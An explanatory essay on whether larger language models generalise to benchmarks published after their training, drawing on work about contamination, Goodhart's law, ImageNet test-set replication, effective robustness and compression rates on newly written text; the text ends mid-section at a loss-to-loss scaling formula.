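# Larger AI models on future benchmarks: the bitter lesson and theories of proxy failure

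## Benchmarks, scale and proxies

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, and is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers, buyers and the press compare these models mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand exam questions scored by the share of correct answers. High scores bring customers and prestige, so developers aim for them, and a benchmark can then end up measuring preparation instead of ability. Larger models nevertheless often beat smaller ones on future benchmarks. A benchmark counts as future for a given model if its tasks first appeared after that model's training ended.

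### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as an average over all the sequences x₁, …, x_T in the training text. The quantity to maximise is

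Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and P_θ for the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after the earlier tokens. Engineers usually reverse the sign, take the average per token and speak of the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, usefulness or skill at arithmetic.

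This first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly and repeats the errors and abuse in its training text.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual order. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and still trains the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good answers. Next, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lecture slides from UT Austin's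 *How Models Are Made* describe the reward model as "a cheap stand-in for human preference". Where a program can check the answer, developers can skip the reward model and directly reward code that passes its tests or sums that are correct. According to the slides, coding benchmarks also grade models by whether their code passes tests.

### Why test questions must stay out of training

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt sums up benchmarking as splitting data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new technique largely by showing that it beats the best previous score.

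The split exists because a benchmark is meant to measure more than performance on its own questions. As Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?*, it is supposed to show how a model will do on similar but not identical tasks. A model trained on the benchmark's questions and answers can repeat them, and its score then doesn't show how it would do on other questions. The presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats deliberate contamination by developers as malpractice.

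Information can leak from a test set even if no question enters the training data. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching note, describes a hypothetical 100-item test on which an existing method scores 68% and a student's method scores 64%. Chance alone moves a score on a test that short by about five points, so a student who keeps changing small settings and rerunning the test will probably pass 68% eventually, with a method that is no better than before. The note therefore advises that one should ideally use test data only once.

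Hardt remarks that statisticians would have locked the test sets in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet, where the popular ones get millions of downloads. Language models train on text from the internet, and an outsider who tests one usually cannot find out whether its training data included the questions. The main attraction of a future benchmark is therefore that the model cannot have trained on questions that nobody had published when it was trained.

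### Scale, scaling laws and unfamiliar data

Scale means the number of a model's parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation that goes into training it. Developers usually raise all of these together. When they do, the loss falls along a regular curve, and the general form of this scaling law is

loss = a × size^(−b) + c

Here size is whichever measure of scale the researcher varies. The constant a sets how large the removable part of the loss is at the start, and the positive exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks as size grows. The last term, c, is the loss that a model of unlimited size would still have. For language, c corresponds to the unpredictability of text itself, since most sentences could sensibly continue in more than one way.

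*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) uses a version with one such term for parameters and one for data, and lists two published fits in which the parameter exponent is about 0.34 or 0.35. If b is 0.34, the parameter term falls to about 46% of its original size with ten times the parameters and to about 21% with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes a similar share of what remains, so progress by scale alone is steady and expensive. When size is measured by computation, researchers first have to decide which model to count at each budget. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses the one with the lowest loss.

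A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs, and extrapolations from it can be sensitive to the formula they choose. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the results of six language models from the Pythia series with and without the constant c in the formula. Leaving it out changes the exponent by a factor of nearly two. The curve also describes loss on text, so forecasting benchmark scores requires a further step.

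Models also differ in ways other than scale. The UT Austin slides describe an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and only pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Comparing a small old model with a large new one therefore does not isolate the effect of scale.

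Researchers normally measure a model's loss on unseen text from the same sources as its training text. Data from a different source or process is out-of-distribution. The boundary was easy to draw in older work on image recognition, where a system trained on a closed list of categories and a picture from any other category was out-of-distribution. *OODBench* (2026) argues that models trained on data from the open web have no such list. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on simple stories with practically no spelling mistakes, then inserting typing errors into a chosen share of the words. Misspelt text is certainly out-of-distribution for that model. Hardly anyone can be so certain about what is out-of-distribution for a commercial chatbot. Even recently written text may be in-distribution, because a new school algebra problem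 can resemble thousands of old ones.

### Proxy, goal and Goodhart's law

A benchmark score is a proxy, a measure that people optimise in place of a goal they cannot observe directly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give every possible state of affairs s a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s). The decision-maker sees only M and accepts the states in which M(s) reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to increase optimisation pressure, which is how strongly selection or training favours a high value of the proxy.

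This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

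School testing is an everyday example of proxy failure. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor American school district that published each school's test results. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is one month of schooling. In 1986, the last year the district used its old test, the typical school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The district then switched to a new test and the score dropped to 3.7, partly because the new test's norms were harder. By 1990 it had climbed back to 4.3, so the published figures showed an apparent recovery. But when the researchers gave the old test again that year, to 840 pupils in 36 schools, the typical school scored 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 result.

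Koretz and colleagues checked other explanations. They considered whether pupils had tried less hard because the test had no consequences, but pupils came within a month of their official results on a parallel version of the current test that also had none. The schools' ethnic make-up had hardly changed on average. The reading results fit score inflation less well, because scores on the old test fell by about four months even though scores on the new one had barely risen since its introduction. Koretz later told the education magazine Tes that the American studies of score inflation are few but "very, very consistent".

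### Two proxies for ability

Developers of language models use proxies for ability at two points. During pretraining, the proxy is next-token loss, while the goal is a model that can answer questions, write programs and work through problems. The pressure on this proxy is intense because every training step is meant to lower the loss. Later, when developers decide which training recipe to keep or which model to release, the proxy is the benchmark score. The pressure then comes from people choosing among a limited number of candidates, often with competitors' results in mind.

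Loss has held up fairly well as a proxy, with some exceptions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. Plotted against loss on unseen text, the models' average accuracy on five language tasks falls on a single curve, whatever the size or method. Benchmark scores are also a proxy, however, so this result doesn't link loss to ability directly. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model with a pretraining loss of 2.71 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than a model with a loss of 2.61 that differed only in one training setting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in machine translation, loss can keep falling while translation quality declines. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language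 Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports similar failures in models of chemical structures, which researchers still commonly choose by loss.

Opinion divides more sharply over benchmark scores. Fodor holds that developers now fit their models to benchmarks so closely that the scores are poor evidence of general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more mildly describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice. Hardt accepts that Goodhart's warning has force but points to ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. After research teams had competed on it for nearly a decade, the ranking of models, though not their accuracies, still carried over to other collections of images, including one that researchers had built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Language models may not repeat this history, because the ImageNet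 teams knew what their models had trained on.

Post-training makes the two proxies harder to distinguish. A model rewarded for passing programming tests is trained on much the same signal that later determines its score on a programming benchmark.

### A question from a LessWrong reader

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, a post by Mateusz on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, sorts proxy failures by which part of a causal picture the decision-maker got wrong. In a comment, a reader asked for real data showing the pattern that Goodhart's law suggests: new language models that improve on a benchmark published before their training, but not on one published later. The later benchmark corresponds to the test that nobody in the school district was preparing for. The reader also asked about the opposite possibility, that larger models "generalize better to future benchmarks".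 They wanted to know whether this could be explained by the typology or by the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem, and what is missing if neither explains it. They added that a better theory must still allow for some gaming of benchmarks, because Goodhart's law implies that it happens.

The condition is fair but harder to meet than it looks, because Goodhart's law, as usually stated, contains no quantities. It can't be used to predict how far a measure can be optimized before it becomes unreliable, or how much of a gain won't reflect real improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls it a useful warning, not a theorem about every reward model. The law is compatible with a model that gains ten points on an old benchmark and seven on a new one, and also with a model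 that gains ten on the old benchmark and none on the new one.

The reader's question therefore includes one question of fact and two of explanation. Do larger models do better on future benchmarks, and if so, by how much and on what kinds of task? What, if anything, does the bitter lesson imply about optimising an imperfect measure? Can theories of proxy failure explain why a gain on one test only sometimes carries over to the next?

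## What generalising to a future benchmark means

Whether a benchmark counts as future depends on the model. Questions that first appeared in March 2025 are a future benchmark for a model whose training ended in December 2024, but not for one whose training began in 2026. Training includes post-training, so a pretraining cutoff before the benchmark's release isn't enough. A new collection of old exam papers doesn't qualify either, because the model may have been trained on the original papers.

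### Three degrees of novelty

Future benchmarks differ in how much they depart from existing ones. Researchers with a benchmark of school arithmetic problems could write new questions with the same topics, length and difficulty, as several teams have done for language benchmarks. They could keep the problems and change the requirements, for example by adding irrelevant figures or forbidding the usual method. Or they could set a new kind of task, such as keeping a small shop's accounts for a month, where nobody tells the model which sums to do. A model that does well on the new questions has not merely memorised the old ones, but it might still fail at the accounts.

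A model that solved a set of problems can fail on them after even a small change in requirements. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) adds a restriction to the output of Qwen models while they work on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and measures the share of previously solved problems that each model still gets right. Under the mildest restriction, a base model with 0.5 billion parameters still solved 6% and one with 32 billion solved 59%. With post-training, the figures were 6% and 93%. The base models did not improve steadily with size. The 7-billion model still solved only 8%, less than the 3-billion one, and the 72-billion model solved 39%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, models of every size fell towards the level of guessing, which the paper attributes to the answer format. Under the same restriction, scale can therefore appear very useful or useless, depending on the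 task.

### A later date does not guarantee novelty

New questions can also be so similar to a model's training data that the training helps it answer them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, studied this with models that forecast series of numbers, such as hourly temperatures. They compared thirteen methods: four classical statistical methods, three that learned from each dataset separately, and six models pretrained on large collections of other series. Every method forecast values from 1 January 2026 onwards. The six pretrained models were all released before that date, so none could have seen the outcomes.

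The test covered seven groups of series: daily, weekly and monthly visits to Wikipedia pages, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. Pretrained models did best in five groups. On electricity, a classical method called Theta ranked first, though not by a statistically clear margin. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than any other, including one that repeats the previous week's values. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia visits, where the best one's average error was 28% lower than the best classical method's.

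Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the regularity nor the noisiness of the series explained the differences, so they looked at training data. The developers of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families, describe its training collection as mostly Wikipedia visits, running to late 2023. Wikipedia series might suit all pretrained models, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with a rival family, Chronos, on identical series, where any peculiarity of the data would affect both. TimesFM ranked on average 0.53 places better than Chronos on 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on 754 other series.

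Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the effect modest and treat it as an association, since it rests on one documented training collection and one matching subject. It still shows that although a later date rules out contamination, it doesn't rule out test-task training, which means training on material of the same kind as the benchmark. To rule out both, researchers need a subject missing from the training data, which they can find only if developers disclose what they trained on.

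### Four measures of success

Researchers who report that models "generalise" to a new benchmark may be measuring any of four things, which can diverge widely. In this invented example, a small model scores 60% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one meant to test the same thing, while a large model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 75% on the new one.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
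| Score on the new benchmark | 50% | 75% |
| Score gap (old score minus new score) | 10 points | 15 points |
| Rank on the old and new benchmarks | second on both | first on both |
| Effective robustness | needs results from other models | needs results from other models |

The large model has the wider gap and also the better new score. A writer could correctly cite these figures to show either that larger models depend more on familiar questions or that they generalise better. The new score matters most for choosing a model for new work, while the gap matters for judging how far published scores are inflated. A buyer who only uses the old benchmark to pick the best model just needs the ranking to be stable.

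Effective robustness comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The function β gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy, and researchers estimate it by fitting a line to many standard models. Taori and colleagues motivate the definition with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The latter does slightly better on the unfamiliar data, but only because it was so much better to begin with.

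In the invented example, two models are too few to estimate β, because a line fits any two points exactly. If results from many other models predicted 78% for a model with an old score of 90%, the large model's effective robustness would be minus 3 points, though it would still have the best new score.

### Ability, familiarity and noise

A simple model helps in interpreting such figures:

old score = ability + familiarity + noise

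new score = ability + noise

Ability is the part of a score that carries over to new tasks. Familiarity is the part that comes from contamination or training on the test task, and noise is luck, such as which questions were on the test. Leaving noise aside, the small model in the example gets 50 points from ability and 10 from familiarity, and the large model gets 75 and 15. The large model's lead therefore shrinks from 30 points to 25 on the new benchmark. It would disappear only if familiarity accounted for all 30 points of the original lead.

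Under the model's assumptions, familiarity contributes nothing to the new score. The Wikipedia forecasts suggest this can be wrong, because practice on the same kind of material may also help with fresh questions. When it does, the new score overstates ability on less familiar work.

The model also assumes that the two benchmarks are equally hard. If the new one is harder and lowers every model's score by 10 points, difficulty explains the small model's whole gap, and familiarity explains 5 points of the large model's gap rather than 15. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

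Score ceilings cause a different problem. Several strong models may all score about 98% on an easy old benchmark, where the maximum is 100%, and then differ widely on a harder new one. The models may already have differed in abilities that the old benchmark was too easy to measure.

Larger models are often newer, so they may also benefit from improvements in training, and a benchmark published after the older model was trained may be in the newer one's training data. Comparing several sizes from one family, released together, avoids most of this. But developers of closed models usually don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders compare an expensive model with a cheap one and infer that the expensive one is larger.

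### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Researchers in image recognition met these problems before language models became prominent. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and paid online workers to confirm what each showed. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

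Accuracy fell for every model, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

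By this formula, a model with 60% on the old test loses 13.6 points and one with 80% loses 11.4, so better models had slightly smaller gaps. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the gap shrank more as accuracy rose.

Recht and colleagues divide the gap into three parts: the effect of tuning models to the old test set, a systematic difference between the old and new pictures, and chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Tuning should have affected later models more, since they came after more years of trial and error on the same test. Scores would then have risen faster on the old pictures than on the new ones, but they rose faster on the new ones. They concluded that the new pictures were probably harder. They acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

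They also showed how much small decisions about choosing pictures affect accuracy. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed the named object. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original by this measure, but rose by 2.1 points on the version with the clearest pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that even the closest version had not matched the original in difficulty. Recht's team had estimated agreement from about ten workers per picture, so some unclear pictures scored high by chance. More such pictures got into the new test because the Flickr candidates were less clear on average than ImageNet's pictures, which had already been through a selection. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about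 each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points, so most of the apparent failure to generalise came from the way the new test was made.

### Why difficulty alone can preserve the ranking

Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why the results fell on a line, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image classifier has a skill s and each picture a difficulty τ. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

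accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test with a different μ or σ changes the models' accuracy but not their ranking, because accuracy still rises with skill. If we apply the inverse of Φ to each model's old and new scores and plot one against the other, the points lie on a straight line.

In this model, a harder test doesn't lower every classifier's score by the same number of points. Suppose that all the questions in the earlier invented example become harder by the same amount, just enough to take the small model from 60% to 50%. The large model then falls from 90% to about 85%. If it actually scores 75%, one might suspect that familiarity with the old test had raised its score more than the small model's. But a new test that was both harder and more mixed in difficulty could produce 50% and 75% even if neither model was familiar with the old one. Scores from many models help, because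 one can then check whether a particular model falls below the common line.

### Accuracy on the line

The pattern extends well beyond rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their ordinary accuracy with their accuracy on several kinds of out-of-distribution data. After rescaling as above, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the new ImageNet pictures and 98.4% on satellite photographs. For the satellite photographs, the models trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and the test score was their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region of the world where they did worst. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

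A larger model on such a line has zero effective robustness, but it still does better on unfamiliar data, simply because it does better on familiar data.

Some changes of data produced no line. In one test, models had to recognise tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from their training data. Models with about 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. A high ordinary score was therefore almost useless for predicting how a given model would do at the new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

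Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out what moves a model above the line. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that increased effective robustness on several natural changes of data, and the gains were small. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points on the new ImageNet test. Quantity alone was not enough, since a model trained on 300 million pictures from another collection came out slightly below the line.

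In 2021, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied network size and the amount of training data separately in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Going from one million to 13 million pictures, with ten times as many training steps, reduced errors on out-of-distribution tests by 20 to 30%. Replacing a standard network with a deeper one, three times as wide, reduced them by 5 to 20%. A 20% reduction means 40 errors instead of 50. The larger network could get worse if it trained for too long on too few pictures. These reductions include the improvement that ordinary accuracy would predict, so they don't conflict with the finding that size often adds little effective robustness.

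### What researchers have found since

Later work on images has confirmed that scale helps and questioned how much a straight line proves. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 pretrained image models with between 3 million and 600 million parameters. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally gave better results on out-of-distribution pictures. On one benchmark of household objects, a large model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.4%, against 64.7% for a standard network with the best of the special training methods. The researchers left out models with the largest pretraining datasets because those datasets might have contained the test pictures.

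A line through average scores can hide groups of examples on which more accurate models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. The likely cause is that models use shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, which improve ordinary accuracy but fail when the surroundings change. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would make shortcuts harmful. If so, improvements carry over so reliably partly because of which tests researchers chose.

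The results for language models are more mixed. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On all three kinds of task, larger versions needed fewer training examples to reach a given ordinary accuracy. Their average effective robustness improved on the reviews but barely changed on the other two. In one of the review tests, models trained on single sentences had to judge whole paragraphs. The larger models improved on the sentences but not on the paragraphs, so their effective robustness fell.

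Similarly, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that search models perform better on out-of-distribution searches as they get larger, but improve more slowly there than on in-distribution searches. On ImageNet, by contrast, each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest parallel to accuracy on the line in pretraining. The team took more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and compared their loss on ordinary text with their loss on correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data followed nearly the same curve whatever their size, but changing the data changed the curve. Two models with the same training data and the same loss on ordinary text should therefore do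 about equally well on the questions, even if one is much larger. On this account, a larger model does better mainly because it reaches a lower loss. However, the models the team trained for its main experiments had only about 420 million parameters, and a model can have a lower loss on the correct answer without choosing it.

### Whether success on one new test predicts success on another

Most of these studies compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy on an unfamiliar test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test also does so on others. The task was to judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second, so guessing scores 50%. They fine-tuned models from three families, each on at most 128 examples from one of two datasets, and tested them on seven other datasets.

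The models were OPT with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, OLMo2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion, and SmolLM with 3 billion. The benefit of size varied greatly between tests. After fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, the smallest OPT model scored 78.6% on MNLI, which covers a wider range of writing, and the largest scored 86.0%. On PAWS, which uses misleadingly similar sentences, they scored 50.6% and 49.7%, no better than guessing. Among the OLMo2 models, the 13-billion one did worse than the 7-billion one on all seven unfamiliar tests, although the 32-billion one did better than both.

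Models that do well on the ordinary test tend to do well on other tests, and this alone makes scores on different tests rise and fall together. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each model's score on every unfamiliar test from its accuracy on the ordinary test at the same point in fine-tuning. The difference between the actual and predicted score is the model's effective robustness. They then calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the differences rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means one rises whenever the other falls.

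No consistent pattern emerged. Correlations did not generally strengthen with model size, and the same two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation between PAWS and RTE, another of the tests, was −0.99 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, −0.93 in the 13-billion one and +0.29 in the 32-billion one. SmolLM, a newer model, gave steadier results than an OPT model of similar size.

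These correlations describe changes during the fine-tuning of a single model, so they don't contradict the finding that larger models often score better. The largest OPT and OLMo2 models scored best in their families on most of the tests. Boglioni and colleagues note that they studied only one kind of task, that the largest models had roughly 30 billion parameters, and that they could not establish whether the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. Within those limits, an unexpectedly good result on one unfamiliar test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next, but ordinary accuracy is still a useful but imperfect guide.

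## Larger models on text written after their training

Predicting newly published text is probably the hardest test to game. It has no questions to leak or answer format to rehearse, and every base model has practised the task, since pretraining consists of predicting text. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models this way, ranging from 135 million to 36 billion parameters. They collected 500 samples of text from July 2026 in each of 14 categories: English fiction, news, encyclopedia articles in English and in other languages, five kinds of scientific paper, and five kinds of program code and documentation.

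### From probabilities to a compression rate

Tan and colleagues' score is a compression rate, the size of a text after ideal compression as a percentage of its original size. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, giving short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones. Anyone with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly. A model that predicts the text better produces a smaller file and so gets a lower compression rate.

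The calculation starts with the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, one with a probability of one eighth costs three, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. Adding these up gives the code length of the whole text:

B = −Σₜ log₂ P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

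This is the pretraining loss in different units, and a loss of 0.69 on a token is the same as one bit. The last step is to divide by the original size. Computers store text in bytes of eight bits each, so

compression rate = 100 × B / (8 × number of bytes)

If a model encodes a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) news item in 640 bits, the compression rate is 8%. A lower rate means better prediction. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The rate excludes the space needed to store the model, often many gigabytes, so it measures prediction but doesn't show how well the model would shrink files in practice.

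### How much size helps

Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all 80 models:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

where P is the number of parameters in billions. It has the same form as the scaling laws for loss.

| Parameters | Fitted compression rate | Bits needed for 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8.53% | 682 |
| 8 billion | 7.08% | 566 |
| 32 billion | 6.50% | 520 |

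Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters saves 116 bits, and going on to 32 billion saves another 46. Each doubling removes about 18% of the part of the rate that size can still reduce. At 32 billion parameters that part is 1.17 points, so if the formula held at all larger sizes, no larger model could lower the rate by more than that. The limit of 5.328 is only an estimate, and it dropped to 5.016 when Tan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 20 models that no model of equal or smaller size had beaten.

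Size accounts for 91.5% of the variation between the models, but the typical error is 0.29 points, nearly as large as the change the curve predicts from doubling the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training methods and data evidently matter too. Averaged over the 14 categories, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a recent model, has a rate of 6.98%, compared with 7.23% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which came out in 2023.

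Qwen2.5, a model family released in 2024, allows a cleaner comparison. Tan and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their average rates, from smallest to largest, are 9.21%, 8.00%, 7.55%, 7.05%, 6.62% and 6.45%, where lower is better. The rate also improved with every step up in size in each of the 14 categories. Since these models came out well over a year before July 2026, this is good evidence that larger models predict future text better.

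Small models may perform worse partly because they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with randomly chosen settings, such as how much each training step changes the model. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings is therefore more likely to tune a small model badly than a large one. This probably matters less in Tan and colleagues' comparison, where even the smallest model has 135 million parameters.

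The benefit of size depends on the kind of text. The exponent in the fitted curve is −0.317 for code and −0.146 for English fiction, so doubling a model's size removes about 20% of the reducible part for code and 10% for fiction. Between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the fitted rate falls from 7.2% to 5.1% for code and from 11.7% to 9.5% for fiction. These drops are about the same in percentage points, but the relative drop is 29% for code and 19% for fiction.

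Model size predicts performance least well on encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, where it explains 59% of the variation. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 9.17% on these articles, better than the 12.74% for Falcon3 with 7 billion (lower is better). On C++ code, the Falcon model did better, scoring 4.24% against 6.46% for the Gemma model. This is probably because their developers trained them on different mixtures of languages.

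Tan and colleagues warn that a recent publication date cannot guarantee that a text was absent from a model's training data. Developers do not always say exactly when their training data ends, and a text published in July 2026 may have appeared elsewhere earlier. The texts also become less useful with time, because new models may train on them.

### Larger models still go out of date

An experiment in *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) suggests that larger models are no better than smaller ones at coping with text written after their training. The researchers trained models on news and scientific abstracts up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained other models on equally large collections that included articles from those two years, but not the test articles.

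They measured perplexity, a way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The outdated models had a perplexity 6% to 16% higher than the up-to-date ones, depending on the collection, and the difference grew month by month. It was largest for names and numbers. Words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of about 695 at their first appearance in an article and about 76 at their second, if the first was still within the stretch of text that the model could use.

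Lazaridou and colleagues then increased the outdated model from 287 million to 448 million parameters. Its perplexity on the future articles improved by 5.5%, but it went out of date at about the same speed. By the end of 2019, the smaller up-to-date model predicted the news better than the larger outdated one. A better score on new text is therefore different from a slower decline, just as a new score is different from a score gap. Because the two models were close in size and very small by today's standards, the experiment doesn't show whether a hundredfold increase would slow the decline.

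Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, found the same kind of decline in later models. They tested how well models compressed text from each month between 2017 and 2023. The first LLaMA models were trained mostly on web pages from 2017 to 2020, and Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022. Both did about equally well on BBC news up to early 2020. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff and declined after that. The models had much less trouble with scientific papers than with news or code. They may have trained on some of the older articles, which would have given them an unfair advantage on those articles and could explain part of the decline.

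A larger model can do better than a smaller one even when both are very outdated. Tan and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the 7-billion-parameter version in all 14 categories, on text written nearly four years after the models' pretraining data ended.

### Predicting loss on one dataset from loss on another

So far the test has been ordinary text. Researchers use loss-to-loss scaling to connect it to tasks: they plot a model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another and look for a curve that many models share. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose 6,000 checkpoints the previous section described, used this formula:

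loss on y = K × (loss on x − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

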